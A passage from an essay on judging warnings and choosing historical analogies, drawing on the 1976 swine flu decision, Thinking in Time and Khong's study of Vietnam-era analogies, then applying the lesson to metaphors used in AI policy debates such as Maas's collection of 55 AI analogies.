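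Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) complains that only small parts of *Warnings* explain how to recognise a good warning. The reviewer thinks that Clarke and Eddy chose their cases better than most people would, but doubts that they managed to explain how. That criticism seems fair. Clarke's advice to institutions in *Cultivating Cassandras* is more useful. He wants managers to encourage dissent from qualified experts. In 1976 the most useful dissenter was Alexander, who asked when to stop.

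### Choosing a historical comparison

Neustadt later wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) with the historian Ernest May. They advise decision-makers to write down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present, and then to list how it resembles a past case and how it differs. For officials comparing 1976 with 1918, the similarities would have included a related virus and almost no immunity among people under 50. The differences would have included antibiotics, a vaccine, and a virus that seemed unable to spread beyond one army camp. The book also turned Alexander's question into a general rule of asking what new facts, by what date, would change your mind.

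A list of likenesses and differences doesn't show how much each one matters. The virus's failure to spread was probably more important than all the likenesses together, but someone who already feared another 1918 pandemic could write it down and carry on as before.

Yuen Foong Khong found much the same in *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of why American leaders went to war in Vietnam in 1965. Officials compared Vietnam with the Korean War and with the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France gave in to Hitler. Khong thinks Korea influenced them most. It suggested that American force could save South Vietnam but that too much might bring China into the war, which helps explain why they escalated gradually. George Ball, a senior diplomat, instead compared Vietnam with France's defeat there in 1954. His comparison was closer to what happened, but it persuaded few of his colleagues.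 Khong argues that people tend to pick comparisons for superficial similarities and then keep them when contrary evidence appears.

The Rockefeller Foundation applies this lesson to AI. Vietnam was not Munich or Korea, and the Foundation expects AI to be more complicated than any single metaphor, such as "an FDA for AI", the proposal to model AI regulation on the American drug regulator.

Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, and Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) describes newer attempts to classify such metaphors. Some of Maas's analogies describe what AI is, such as a brain or an alien. Others describe how people use it or how it affects society, such as a weapon or a pollutant. Each suggests a different policy. Comparing AI to electricity suggests that governments should consider spreading it widely, while comparing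 it to nuclear weapons suggests that they should consider keeping it from spreading.

Maas does not want people to give up analogies, and he thinks doing so may be impossible. He worries that choosing one analogy hides the others, and that the chosen analogy can leave out an important trait of the technology or suggest one it doesn't have. Laws based on a bad analogy can last long after people have noticed the mistake. He also cites evidence that metaphors have limited power. In a 2011 study, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured policing and punishment more than those who read about it as a "virus", but a majority of both groups favoured them.

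He goes too far in suggesting that an analogy can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That may be true when someone calls AI a brain. But someone who says that AI today is like the virus in February 2020 is predicting that great disruption will follow, which could turn out to be wrong.
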